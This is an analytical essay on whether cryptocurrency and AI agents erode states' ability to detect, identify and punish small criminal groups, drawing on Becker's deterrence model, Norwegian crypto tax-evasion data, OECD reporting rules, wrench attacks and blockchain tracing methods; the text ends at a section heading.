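# Will AI Combined with Cryptocurrency Erode the State's Enforcement Advantage over Small Groups?

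## What is the state's enforcement advantage, and how do cryptocurrency and AI agents bear on it?

A state's enforcement advantage is its ability to detect, identify, reach and punish a small group of lawbreakers at a cost it can bear, and so to deter others. A small group here means a private group of one to a few hundred people without state backing, such as a fraud ring, a handful of drug sellers or a family hiding income from the tax office. An offender is anyone who breaks the state's laws, whatever the merits of those laws. This includes both a dissident who pays for a banned newspaper and a thief who empties a pension account, and a tool that protects one from enforcement will often protect the other.

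Much of the state's enforcement advantage comes from small groups' need to move money and rely on helpers. For a long time, moving money meant carrying cash or using banks, which a state can compel to open their books. Helpers quarrel, talk and get arrested. Cryptocurrency is digital money that runs on a shared record kept by many computers, with no bank in the middle, so it offers another way to move money. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, so it offers a way to get work done with fewer people. Since the 1980s, some writers have expected encryption and digital money to shift coercive power from states to individuals and small groups.

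### Five steps of enforcement

To enforce the law against a fraud ring, a state must first learn that a fraud took place, then identify the people responsible, and then reach either them or their assets. It may reach only one of these. For example, a court may seize the money of somebody living safely abroad, or jail somebody whose money is never found. The fourth step is the penalty. The fifth is deterrence, which occurs when other people hear about the case and decide that the same could happen to them.

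The chance that an offence ends in punishment is roughly the product of the chances at the first four steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the state detects half of all frauds, identifies the culprits in half of those, reaches half of the people it identifies and successfully penalizes 80% of those it reaches. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%. Halving any one of these rates would halve that chance. But a technology that doubled detection and halved reach would leave it at 10%, so listing the ways a technology helps criminals is not enough to show that it makes punishment less likely.

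### When an offence pays

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 paper, assumed that people offend when they expect to do better by it than by any other use of their time and resources. His formula for the expected value of an offence is *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *p* is the chance of conviction, *f* the penalty in money terms, *Y* the income from the offence and *U* the satisfaction that a given income brings. For somebody indifferent to risk, satisfaction simply tracks money and the formula shrinks to *Y* − *pf*. Split *Y* into the gain *g* and the offender's own cost *c*, counting in *c* whatever the offender could have earned honestly, and an offence pays when

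*g* > *c* + *p* × *f*

Suppose a ring expects to make $200,000 from a fraud (all numbers in this example are illustrative). Its costs, including lost wages, are $60,000. The penalty, including confiscation and the money value of years in prison, is $1 million. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the costs plus the expected penalty come to $160,000, so the fraud pays. At 15% they come to $210,000, and it doesn't. The break-even point is 14%. If a new tool cuts the ring's costs to $30,000, the break-even point rises to 17%, and police who still catch 15% of such rings no longer deter this one.

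Harsher sentences probably can't restore the deterrence a state loses when it gets worse at detection, identification or reach. In theory they could, since only the product of *p* and *f* matters to a risk-neutral offender. They would even save money, because long sentences for a few people can cost less than enough police to catch many. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished so severely while catching so few offenders. But Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed the economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of decent legal jobs, and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

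In Becker's model, the cost of enforcement depends on how many offences end in conviction, so holding *p* steady gets more expensive as offences multiply. If the police can carry 100 cases a year to conviction, then 1,000 offences mean a 10% chance of punishment and 2,000 offences mean 5%. The lower chance then tempts people whom a 10% chance would have deterred. Wages made up 85–90% of American police costs when Becker wrote, according to a government commission he cites, but he expected technology such as fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers to make enforcement cheaper.

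### How a cryptocurrency payment works

Becker remarked in passing that cash suits illegal trade because it leaves no record of the transaction, but Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, does leave one.

A Bitcoin user's wallet holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and a public key that the software computes from it. An address derived from the public key serves as the account number. The software can make new keys at any moment, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has to register or show identification to open an account. To pay someone, the wallet writes a message transferring coins to the recipient and signs it with the private key. Anyone can check the signature against the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

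That leaves the problem of spending the same coin twice, which a bank prevents by keeping the accounts. Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the system, solved it by announcing every transaction publicly and having a network of computers agree on a single order of events. The computers gather new transactions into a block and race to solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computation; the winner adds its block to the chain. Each block carries a digital fingerprint of the one before. To change an old payment, a cheat would have to redo the puzzle for that block and for every later one, while the rest of the network kept adding more. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power would manage to overturn a payment six blocks deep about once in 4,000 tries. (Some other blockchains, Ethereum among them, choose who adds the next block without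 a computing race.)

So a court has no bank to instruct, and nobody can reverse the payment. But anybody can read the record for as long as the network runs. Nakamoto compared this to a stock exchange's tape, which shows the time and size of trades without the traders' names, and advised using a new key pair for each transaction. But Nakamoto conceded that a payment drawing on several addresses reveals that one owner controls them all, and that linking a name to one key can then expose the owner's other transactions. Some investigators now specialize in tracing owners this way.

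Users who want more privacy have two main tools. Mixers pool many people's coins and pay them out again to hide who paid whom. Privacy coins have this protection built into the currency. Monero conceals senders, recipients and amounts, and Zcash can prove mathematically that a transaction followed the rules without disclosing its contents.

A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency, nearly always the US dollar. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put the total value of stablecoins in October 2025 at $316 billion in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). Companies issue most stablecoins and can usually program them to block or freeze the holdings at a given address.

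Stablecoins can be frozen because they run on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that move funds when their conditions are met. A smart contract can also work with nobody in charge. For example, it might hold a buyer's money and release it on proof of delivery, and in most cases not even its author can change the code later. But most users eventually want ordinary money or goods. They convert their cryptocurrency at an off-ramp, typically an exchange company that has to check its customers' identities.

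### What AI agents could do by late 2026

Given a goal, an AI agent might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, without a person directing each step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by their time horizon, which is the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for the leading model in January 2026 and about 12 hours for its successor a few weeks later, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second figure. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a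 working week, and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Agents did worse on tasks where success could not be checked automatically. For example, METR's staff had models design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Much criminal work is easy to check, such as whether a password works, but decisions about whom to trust or when to stop are not.

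### Which steps each technology touches

| Technology | Step | Effect on the state's position |
|---|---|---|
| Public blockchain | Detecting, identifying | Helps: a lasting record of every payment, though under pseudonyms |
| Self-custody (holding one's own keys) | Reaching assets | Hurts: no bank or exchange that a court can order to hand over the funds |
| Mixers and privacy coins | Identifying | Hurts: the trail from payer to recipient fades or disappears |
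| Stablecoins with an issuer | Reaching assets, imposing a penalty | Helps: the issuer can freeze tokens, even before anyone knows whose they are |
| Smart contracts | Reaching assets, imposing a penalty | Hurts where nobody controls the program; otherwise depends on who does |
| Off-ramps | Identifying, reaching assets | Helps: identity checks tie names to addresses |
| AI agents | All five | Either way: cheaper labour for offenders and for investigators |

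Nothing in the table physically protects an offender. Cryptocurrency can put money out of reach, but a person who lives in the country whose law he breaks is as easy to arrest as ever once the police know who he is. Enforcement against such people therefore depends mostly on identifying them. When the offender lives abroad, under a government that won't help, reaching him becomes the hard part.

How far cryptocurrency puts assets beyond the state's reach is disputed. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that blockchains defeat the usual financial controls by design, because accounts generally cannot be frozen or transactions halted. That is true of bitcoin in a private wallet, but not of most of what offenders use. The analytics company Chainalysis counted $154 billion of illicit cryptocurrency transactions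 in 2025. By its figures, which FATF cites, 84% of that was in stablecoins, most of which someone can freeze. Marino and Juels acknowledge the freezing powers but take the tokens' continued popularity with launderers as a sign that those powers are limited.

One case supports both readings. A stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial conglomerate that laundered money for organised crime. The conglomerate then launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing, as FATF (2026) describes in its July update on cryptocurrency rules. The freeze did enough damage to make avoiding another worthwhile, and a business of that size, at least, could find a way to do so. It is unclear whether many people will accept the new stablecoin.

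Off-ramps are a chokepoint, an intermediary that many users must go through and that a state can compel, but they work as one only where states use that power. In FATF's 2026 survey, 83% of responding jurisdictions had passed the Travel Rule, which makes cryptocurrency businesses send the payer's and recipient's details along with a transfer. Almost half of the jurisdictions with such a law had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it. An offender who can pay suppliers directly in stablecoins may not need an off-ramp. FATF knows of such cases but has little data on how common they are.

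### What would count as erosion

The state's enforcement advantage erodes if offenders become less likely to be punished, if seizures shrink, if offenders earn more, or if enforcement costs more for the same result. None of these changes is easy to observe.

Estimating the chance of punishment requires a count of all offences, including undetected ones. States are mostly guessing at that count for direct transfers between private wallets. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such transfers for FATF, 58 rated it high, but only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect and assess data on them.

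Seizures are informative only as a share of offenders' revenue, since a growing criminal market can produce record seizures while the state falls behind. They also need a baseline for comparison. After its October summit, the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, an alliance of public bodies, companies and charities, concluded in *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) that compliance across the whole financial system, including banks, costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, that recorded confiscations are small by comparison, and that nobody measures how much crime the effort prevents. A low seizure rate for cryptocurrency therefore shows erosion only if it is lower than the already poor rate for bank money and cash.

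Income means what offenders keep after costs and confiscation, so transaction totals like the $154 billion are a bad proxy because they add up transfers, not profits. Enforcement costs should be compared for the same results. A police force that spends twice as much to keep the chance of punishment at 10% has lost some of its advantage, even though its conviction rate looks steady.

Crime can rise without the state losing power. In Becker's condition, offences can multiply because *g* goes up (more people keep savings online, say) or because honest wages fall, while the state detects, identifies, reaches and punishes as well as before. A legislature can also create thousands of offences by banning something. Offender income may rise in these cases too, so it is the weakest of the four measures when it moves alone. The case for erosion is much stronger if the chance of punishment falls at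 an unchanged budget, or if the state has to pay more for each conviction. Recorded crime may also fall without any gain in state power, because victims have given up reporting it.

Evidence about governments should be considered separately from evidence about small groups. In February 2025 North Korean state hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion from a cryptocurrency firm and moved it through more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. Their government shelters them from arrest, and would do so even if they had stolen dollars from a bank. A private gang that moved money the same way would still have to live in some country, where its members could be arrested.

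## Why did some writers expect digital money to weaken states, and has it?

The expectation that encryption would weaken states predates Bitcoin by about twenty years. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, set it out in a one-page manifesto for a 1988 cryptography conference. According to *Crypto Anarchy*, an online history of the resulting movement, he later read the manifesto aloud at the first meeting of the Cypherpunks, a group of programmers who wanted to protect privacy with software.

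May predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* that two people would soon be able to exchange messages, do business and agree contracts without learning each other's legal names. Their computers would encrypt each message and pass it through so many other computers that nobody could trace it. Strangers would trust each other based on their online reputations. May expected these changes to transform the state's "ability to tax and control economic interactions", and thought faster computers would make them "essentially unstoppable" within ten years.

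He acknowledged that criminals would benefit as well as dissidents. Governments would warn about drug dealers and tax evaders, he wrote, and many of their concerns would be valid. There might even be anonymous markets for assassination and extortion. But he thought none of this would halt the spread of the technology. He compared cryptography to printing, which had weakened the medieval guilds. He didn't explain how people would pay each other. The cryptographer David Chaum had designed untraceable electronic cash a few years earlier, but a bank had to issue it, and a court could give that bank orders.

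### The returns to violence

The fullest version of the thesis came in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times*. They explained the rise and fall of states by the returns to violence, meaning what an organisation gains from using or threatening force, compared with what the force costs. A steelworks can't be moved, so whoever controls the land under it can tax it, and controlling a lot of land is profitable. But if wealth comes mostly from ideas, its owners can take it to another country or keep it on a network, and controlling land brings in less.

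They thought encryption would complete the weakening of states, because it would soon make online transactions "almost impossible for tax collectors to capture". Governments would have to compete for mobile, talented people and could charge them no more than public services were worth to them. They predicted that governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50–70%, large-scale redistribution would collapse, and small jurisdictions would do better than big ones.

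The book is more pessimistic than its reputation suggests. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected cheap computing to let smaller groups use violence effectively, which would strengthen gangs and weaken armies. They expected crime to rise and become more local and random, and threatened governments to respond with harsh and often covert force. That last forecast makes the thesis harder to refute, because it would be confirmed whether a government gave way or cracked down.

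Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the exchange Coinbase, updated the idea for cryptocurrency in *The Network State* (2022). He proposed that people who share a moral purpose gather online, then build up a common treasury, buy scattered pieces of land around the world and finally seek diplomatic recognition. A blockchain would hold the community's money and records and prove its size to outsiders. Like May, he argued that strong encryption beats state violence, because a government can't intercept a payment or read a message without the keys. But his plan needs the consent of existing states, which would have to recognize the new one. His own experiment, the Network School, opened in Malaysia in 2024, and its residents live under Malaysian law.

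The argument that these writers share runs roughly as follows.

1. A state taxes people and enforces its laws by threatening persons and property that it can find and reach.
2. Encryption lets people talk, trade and hold money without the state learning who they are or what they own.
3. A growing part of the world's wealth is information, or money stored as information, and its owners can move it anywhere.
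4. So it costs a state more to find and take wealth, and threats of force bring in less (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Computing lets small groups do things that once took a large organisation, including attacking others and defending themselves.
6. States that can't hold on to wealth by force must compete for it, by charging less.
7. So taxation shrinks, and power passes to individuals, small jurisdictions and private groups (from 4, 5 and 6).

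The step to 4 is weaker than it looks, because premise 1 covers people as well as property, while premise 2 covers only money and messages. Hiding a fortune doesn't hide its owner, who will want to spend some of it where others can see. The argument also needs the premise that people can enjoy hidden wealth without exposing themselves, and none of the three texts offers much support for it.

Several forecasts in these texts are specific enough to check:

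- Untraceable dealing becomes practical and unstoppable by about 1998 (May).
- Taxing capacity falls by 50–70% (Davidson and Rees-Mogg, who gave no exact date but expected the change early in the new millennium).
- An untaxed online economy becomes the world's largest by the 2010s, and by 2025 has many millions of participants, some of them worth over $10 billion (the same book).
- Physical threats lose their force online, while small-scale violence and organised crime grow (the same book).
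- Online communities acquire land and diplomatic recognition (Srinivasan).

May was wrong about the date. Bitcoin started only in 2009, and its payments are public. Online commerce did become enormous and gave some people fortunes of far more than $10 billion, but they mostly made their money from companies with offices, bank accounts and tax departments. Amazon collects sales tax for American states, which can deal with one large company more easily than with thousands of shopkeepers.

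### Why others expected states to cope

The sociologist Charles Tilly also compared governments to protection rackets, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), but he drew a different lesson. European rulers needed money to win wars, so they built tax offices and courts, disarmed rivals at home and protected the subjects who paid. Rulers who did this badly lost their lands to more effective ones. If Tilly is right, a state that survives a threat to its revenue or security can become more capable as a result. For example, the United States began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the Second World War, and has done so ever since.

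Tilly's later work also partly supports the other side. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he described rulers who depended on merchants with mobile wealth and had to bargain with them, often granting them a say in government. Mobile wealth can therefore change the terms on which people pay tax, but it did not abolish those states. His evidence comes from centuries of European war, though, so it can't settle whether a state can adapt to a technology that hides wealth as well as moving it.

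In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that governments control the internet mainly through intermediaries such as access providers, search engines and payment companies, which have staff and property that a court can reach. Their best-known case began in 2000, when a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo objected that it couldn't tell where its users were, but experts told the court that network addresses would reveal the location of about 70% of French users. Yahoo, which had assets in France, soon banned the items altogether. Pressure on intermediaries can work even if some users get around it, as long as it makes the forbidden thing troublesome enough that most people don't bother.

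The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Cryptocurrency is a hard test for this theory because Bitcoin needs no intermediary, yet most users have gone back to intermediaries by keeping their coins with exchanges or holding stablecoins. Farrell and Newman wrote about states coercing other states, most obviously through financial sanctions. Their theory covers small groups only by extension, but a gang has less chance than a government of building a rival hub.

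In a 2018 debate at Stanford with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel suggested that crypto is libertarian and AI is communist. He meant that cryptocurrency disperses power, while AI favours whoever has the most data and computers, such as a government that watches its whole population. This was more a remark than a theory, and he made it before AI agents existed.

Cohen (2025), a law professor at Georgetown, cites research in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* finding that biometric surveillance and generative AI favour the states and companies that already dominate, because these technologies need networks of sensors, large datasets and a great deal of computing power. But she also disputes that power lost by the state goes to individuals in general. She argues that much of it has gone to a few extremely rich owners of technology companies, whom ordinary economic regulation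 barely restrains. These owners call for an end to state control of money, yet they depend on a strong and wealthy state to enrich themselves, so they want to remodel it in their favour. If she is right, a government could lose control over a few billionaires and still enforce the law against a fraud ring or a family of tax evaders as effectively as before.

The most useful predictions for comparing these theories are about tax. If Davidson and Rees-Mogg were right, tax revenue should have fallen a long way by now, mostly through losses on wealth that can move. Goldsmith and Wu's theory implies that revenue should have held up wherever an intermediary reports to the tax office, with some lost where none does.

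### Tax revenue since 1997

Average tax revenue in the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, was close to a third of GDP in the late 1990s and about 34% in 2023, according to its annual *Revenue Statistics*. A fall of 50–70% would have left it between about 10% and 17%. The share did fall in some countries. In the United States it went from about 28% in 2000 to about 25% in 2023, but Congress passed several large tax cuts in between, which can explain the decline without encryption.

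Even with total tax revenue steady, states might have lost the ability to tax mobile wealth and made up the difference by taxing wages and purchases. Corporate tax rates give some support for this. The average rate in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in the early 2020s, partly because governments were competing for companies. Davidson and Rees-Mogg were partly right about this, but legislators cut the rates openly, and encryption had little to do with it.

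Meanwhile, tax offices have gained a clearer view of offshore accounts. Davidson and Rees-Mogg called cyberspace the ultimate offshore jurisdiction at a time when a foreign bank account was a fairly safe place to hide money. By 2025, 116 jurisdictions were automatically sending one another details of foreigners' financial accounts, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). In 2024 the exchanges covered 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion. The OECD credits exchange of information and related measures, such as voluntary disclosure schemes, with at least €135 billion of extra revenue. That figure is a total over many years and comes from the body that runs the system, but it is evidence against the forecast.

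### Undeclared cryptocurrency in Norway

Cryptocurrency is still too small to noticeably affect a national tax ratio, so a fairer test of the thesis is whether its owners pay the tax they owe. *Crypto Tax Evasion* (Meling, Mogstad and Vestre, 2024) measured this in Norway, which taxes realised gains at 22% and also taxes a single person's wealth above roughly $150,000. Owners there must declare their cryptocurrency even if they owe no tax on it.

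The researchers combined three sets of data for 2021. Tax returns showed that 0.8% of people aged 15 and over declared cryptocurrency, while a national survey found that 6.9% owned some. The difference implies that about 6% of the population, or 88% of owners, had undeclared holdings. The third set was the complete trading records that the tax administration had subpoenaed from Norwegian exchanges. Because these exchanges check customers' government identification, the researchers could match each customer to a tax return.

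The 88% depends on the survey, which only a quarter of those contacted answered. The true rate is higher if some owners didn't disclose their coins, and lower if owners were more likely than others to respond. Either way, it is probably higher than the rates for other income and assets that no third party reports to the tax office. Meling and colleagues cite estimates for Norway and Denmark of 45% for self-employment income, 45% for income earned abroad and 71% for foreign property.

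The matched data, which don't depend on the survey, are more surprising. Of 80,888 people with holdings from Norwegian exchanges, 64,381 (80%) declared nothing, even though the tax administration had their names and trades and told newspapers every year how many investors it had found. Among people who traded only on foreign exchanges or directly on blockchains, 91% declared nothing.

So most owners failed to declare, whether or not the state could see them. The state needed only a subpoena to complete the first two steps of enforcement, detection and identification, for those 64,381 people. It then mostly stopped. Cryptography can't explain why most of them didn't declare, but the penalty may. A Norwegian who fails to declare and gets caught owes the tax plus a 20% surcharge. Someone who owes a tax of *T* therefore saves *T* if the state doesn't act and pays 1.2*T* if it does, so in Becker's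 terms evasion pays whenever the chance of punishment is below 1/1.2, or 83%. (This ignores conscience and the nuisance of dealing with the tax office.) Someone who owes no tax usually faces little or no penalty.

The sums were also small. Meling and colleagues estimate that the average non-declarer evaded between $200 and $1,087 in tax. The lower figure counts only what non-declarers owed on their holdings from Norwegian exchanges. The upper figure assumes they owed at most 5% more than people who did declare. Across roughly 272,000 non-declarers, that comes to between $54 million and $295 million. Even the higher total is about 0.15% of the roughly $200 billion Norway raises in tax each year.

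Enforcement has to be very cheap because there is so little to recover from each person. In November 2020 the tax administration sent reminder letters to all 1,401 people who had declared cryptocurrency for 2018 and then stopped. The letters made them 25 percentage points more likely to declare and brought in just enough money to cover the cost of the letters. The researchers calculated that audits by post would pay for themselves if the tax office could identify the non-declarers, but that auditing people drawn from the general population would do so only within a very narrow range of ages and incomes. They didn't count any deterrent effect on people who received no letter.

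More Norwegians have declared their cryptocurrency since then. CoinGeek's *Norway 30% increase in taxpayers reporting digital asset holdings* gives the tax administration's figure for 2024 as 73,000 people, twice the 2021 number and more than eleven times the 2019 number. But more people own cryptocurrency too. If ownership stayed at the 9.8% that the same survey series found in 2022, about one owner in six declared in 2024, up from one in eight in 2021, and most still did not.

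These averages are a poor guide to the rich, who are the people *The Sovereign Individual* is about. The researchers dropped the top and bottom 1% of tax bills before averaging, as is common in such work, and one person with a hidden billion would outweigh everybody else in the sample. The evidence on the rich is mainly individual cases. Roger Ver, an early Bitcoin investor, did more or less what the book recommends. He took citizenship of Saint Kitts and Nevis, gave up his American citizenship in 2014 and lived abroad. The US Justice Department charged him with hiding bitcoin to avoid the tax due when he gave up his citizenship, and Spanish police arrested him in 2024 at its request. In 2025 he agreed to pay almost $50 million to have the charges dropped. Moving abroad and holding bitcoin didn't put him beyond the reach of the US government, though he kept most of his fortune, and others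 like him may have gone unnoticed.

### Making exchanges report

The Norwegian results help in judging what governments are doing now under the OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF). It requires exchanges and similar businesses to find out where their customers live for tax purposes and report their transactions. The tax authority that receives the report passes it on to the customer's home country. This is the same system governments use for bank accounts, and it relies on intermediaries, as Goldsmith and Wu would have predicted.

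As of December 2026, countries have not yet exchanged any data under CARF. A year earlier, the OECD counted 75 jurisdictions committed to it, including "the vast majority" of crypto centres (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Reporting Rules Committed to by 75 Countries, OECD Says*, 2025). Businesses in the first group of countries started collecting data on January 1, 2026, and the first exchanges are due in 2027.

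The timetable has slipped a little. In June 2025, the OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025) listed 52 jurisdictions that would start by 2027, including Canada, Mexico and Switzerland. Regnology's *Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)*, a guide from a company that sells reporting software, now lists 46 in the first group. Canada and Mexico have moved to a group of 27 that will start in 2028, according to the identity-checking company Sumsub (2026), and the United States is due to start in 2029. An earlier joint statement published by the US Treasury had aimed for 2027.

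Switzerland has also moved to 2028. Its government approved 57 partner jurisdictions on November 25, 2026, including the whole European Union and the United Kingdom (Faridi, 2026, *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting*). Each still has to express interest and meet the OECD's standards before it receives any data. Australia, which also starts in 2028, was still consulting on its draft law in October. *Crypto asset tax transparency* (Australian Treasury, 2026) adds a domestic scheme for transactions involving Australian residents, which would fill the gap left by a system built for customers abroad.

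How much CARF will miss is disputed. Chainalysis estimated that taxable cryptocurrency activity came to at least $457 billion worldwide in 2025, and that CARF covers only 14% of it, according to The Block's *Chainalysis says global crypto taxable activity topped $457 billion in 2025* (2026). The other 86% includes direct transfers between people and trades on decentralised exchanges, which run on smart contracts. But the estimate excludes all activity inside centralised exchanges, which is what CARF was written to catch. CARF's share of all taxable activity must therefore be higher than 14%, though nobody seems to know by how much.

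The tax due is also only a fraction of the taxable activity. The Block reports that Nigeria's $4.4 billion of taxable activity equals 12.3% of government revenue, but if the tax rate were 20%, the amount due would be about 2.5% of revenue. The same rate applied to the global estimate gives roughly $91 billion, while the OECD's members alone raise something like $20 trillion a year. If none of that $91 billion were paid, the loss would be about half a percent, compared with the forecast of 50–70%. The global estimate is a lower bound, but it would have to be a hundred times larger to match the forecast.

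The Norwegian exchange customers suggest that data alone won't bring in much of the money. How a tax office uses the data matters more. Norway fills in most of a taxpayer's return in advance, using reports from employers and banks, but left cryptocurrency for people to add themselves. In 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues analysed Danish audits and found almost no evasion on income that third parties report. Norwegian exchanges come under third-party reporting rules in 2026, according to Crypto News Australia's *Norway Sees 30% Surge in Crypto Declarations as Tax Push Pays Off*, so the next few years should show whether tax evasion on cryptocurrency becomes as rare as it is on wages once an intermediary reports it.

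Even a plain question on a tax form can increase reporting. Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2026) describes how, after the US tax authority added a question about virtual currency, reporting rose most among people who prepare their own returns. Presumably many of them had been careless or confused, so they shouldn't be counted as sovereign individuals.

Determined evaders can still leave the exchanges and hold their own keys, and CARF may push some of them to do so. They could also use an exchange in a country that stays out of CARF. That country would be acting as an ordinary tax haven, undercutting other states, and the evader would depend on its protection.

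### Violence against cryptocurrency holders

Davidson and Rees-Mogg wrote that the threats of physical violence on which politics has always rested would vanish in cyberspace. People who hold large amounts of cryptocurrency now face such threats from criminals, who break into their homes or kidnap them or their relatives, and hurt them until they hand over their keys. People in the industry call these wrench attacks, because an attacker with a five-dollar wrench can get past any encryption by threatening or beating someone who knows the password.

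Criminals had taken more than $30 million in such attacks by the middle of 2026, compared with $58 million in all of 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in *Crypto holders becoming targets for kidnappers* (Moyo, 2026). Chainalysis thinks 2026 could become the worst year on record. *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (Muncaster, 2026) calls this a surge, but if the figure covers about half the year, doubling it gives $60 million, hardly more than in 2025.

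Counts of attacks are rougher. The security company CertiK verified 72 worldwide in 2025, about 75% more than the year before. The true number must be higher, because some victims never go to the police and police records don't always mention cryptocurrency. Dollar totals leave out failed attacks. Still, hundreds of millions of people own some cryptocurrency, and very few will ever be kidnapped. The danger falls mostly on people whose wealth is known and their families. The $58 million is about 4% of what North Korean hackers took from a single company in February 2025.

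Part of the reason, Moyo points out, is that a cryptocurrency holder can transfer millions almost instantly and irreversibly from a phone, often without the protections that surround other financial assets. A robber who forces someone to make a bank transfer faces daily limits and fraud checks, and the bank may be able to recall the money the next morning. In Becker's terms, self-custody raises the robber's gain, so a rise in these attacks is weak evidence that states have become worse at enforcement. The rise does fit the book's other forecast, that small-scale violence would become more profitable.

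France has had some of the worst cases. In January 2025 kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, from his home, cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. Police freed him and his wife within two days and blocked most of the ransom his associates had paid. After more attacks that spring, the interior minister offered cryptocurrency entrepreneurs a priority line to the police and security checks of their homes. French prosecutors charged 25 people, and Moroccan police arrested a suspected organiser living outside France.

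Self-custody thus makes people less dependent on banks but more dependent on the police. Somebody who holds the only key no longer has to worry that a bank will fail or that a court will order it to freeze the account, but they also lose the bank's protection against robbers. Most holders can't afford private guards, though the very rich can. Coinbase spent about $6 million on its chief executive's security in 2024. Davidson and Rees-Mogg would have regarded that as normal, since they expected protection to become a more local and private business.

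Software can replace some of what the bank did. An owner can set up a wallet that needs two keys kept in different cities, or a smart contract that delays large withdrawals for a week. These measures lower the gain a robber expects, but only if the robber knows about them beforehand and believes they work. A kidnapper who finds out afterwards may simply keep the victim for longer. If a company holds the second key, the owner again relies on an intermediary that a court can give orders to.

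Defenders of self-custody reasonably reply that attackers need to know whom to attack, and that identification rules help them find out. In 2020 hackers published the names and home addresses of about 270,000 Ledger customers. CARF will create more lists of owners, held by exchanges and tax offices in dozens of countries, and somebody may leak or sell one. People who stay off the lists by not declaring their coins are safer from that risk, but if they are robbed anyway, they can't report the theft without revealing the undeclared coins to the authorities.

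## Can police trace and seize cryptocurrency?

Someone who reports a cryptocurrency robbery can usually show the police where the money went, because the blockchain records the address that received it. The address does not include a name, but police often find one, at least for bitcoin, using methods that academic researchers worked out by 2013 and that several companies now sell as software. Recovering the money is a separate problem, because knowing which address holds stolen coins does not give anyone the power to move them.

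### From an address to a name

On-chain forensics, the analysis of blockchain records to link transactions to people, exploits the way Bitcoin wallets make payments. When a wallet spends a sum it has received, it must spend all of it, as with a banknote. To pay 0.6 bitcoin from a sum of 0.8, it sends 0.6 to the payee and 0.2 back to its owner, often at a new address. If no single sum is large enough, the wallet combines several.

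Suppose the police buy stolen card numbers from an online seller and then watch what happens to their money. (The amounts are made up, and the example ignores fees.)

| Payment | From | To | What an investigator infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Police: 0.3 | A: 0.3 | A belongs to the seller |
| 2 | A: 0.3 and B: 0.5 | C: 0.6 and D: 0.2 | B has the same owner as A; D is probably the seller's change |
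| 3 | D: 0.2 and E: 0.9 | C: 1.1 | E has the same owner too |

Payment 2 needed the private keys of both A and B, and people rarely share their keys, so one person almost certainly controls both addresses. The guess that D is the same person's change address is less certain. C had received money before, but D had never appeared on the blockchain, as expected if a wallet had just created it to receive change.

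Next the investigator works out that C is a deposit address at an exchange. Exchanges usually give each customer a deposit address and later sweep the deposits into a common pool. Anyone who has deposited a few dollars at the exchange can trace them to that pool, and C's money ends up there too. The police then subpoena the exchange for the name of C's account holder. Starting from one address, they have linked four addresses to the seller, followed 1.7 bitcoin to an exchange and obtained a name. The name may not be the seller's, because criminals also buy accounts that other people opened.

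A wrong guess about change can lead to more errors. If D belonged to a shop that creates a new address for every sale, and the 0.6 bitcoin sent to C was the seller's own savings, Payment 2 would look exactly the same. The next time the shop spent the bitcoin at D together with bitcoin from other sales, the software would add the addresses used for all those sales to the seller's group.

### The 2013 study

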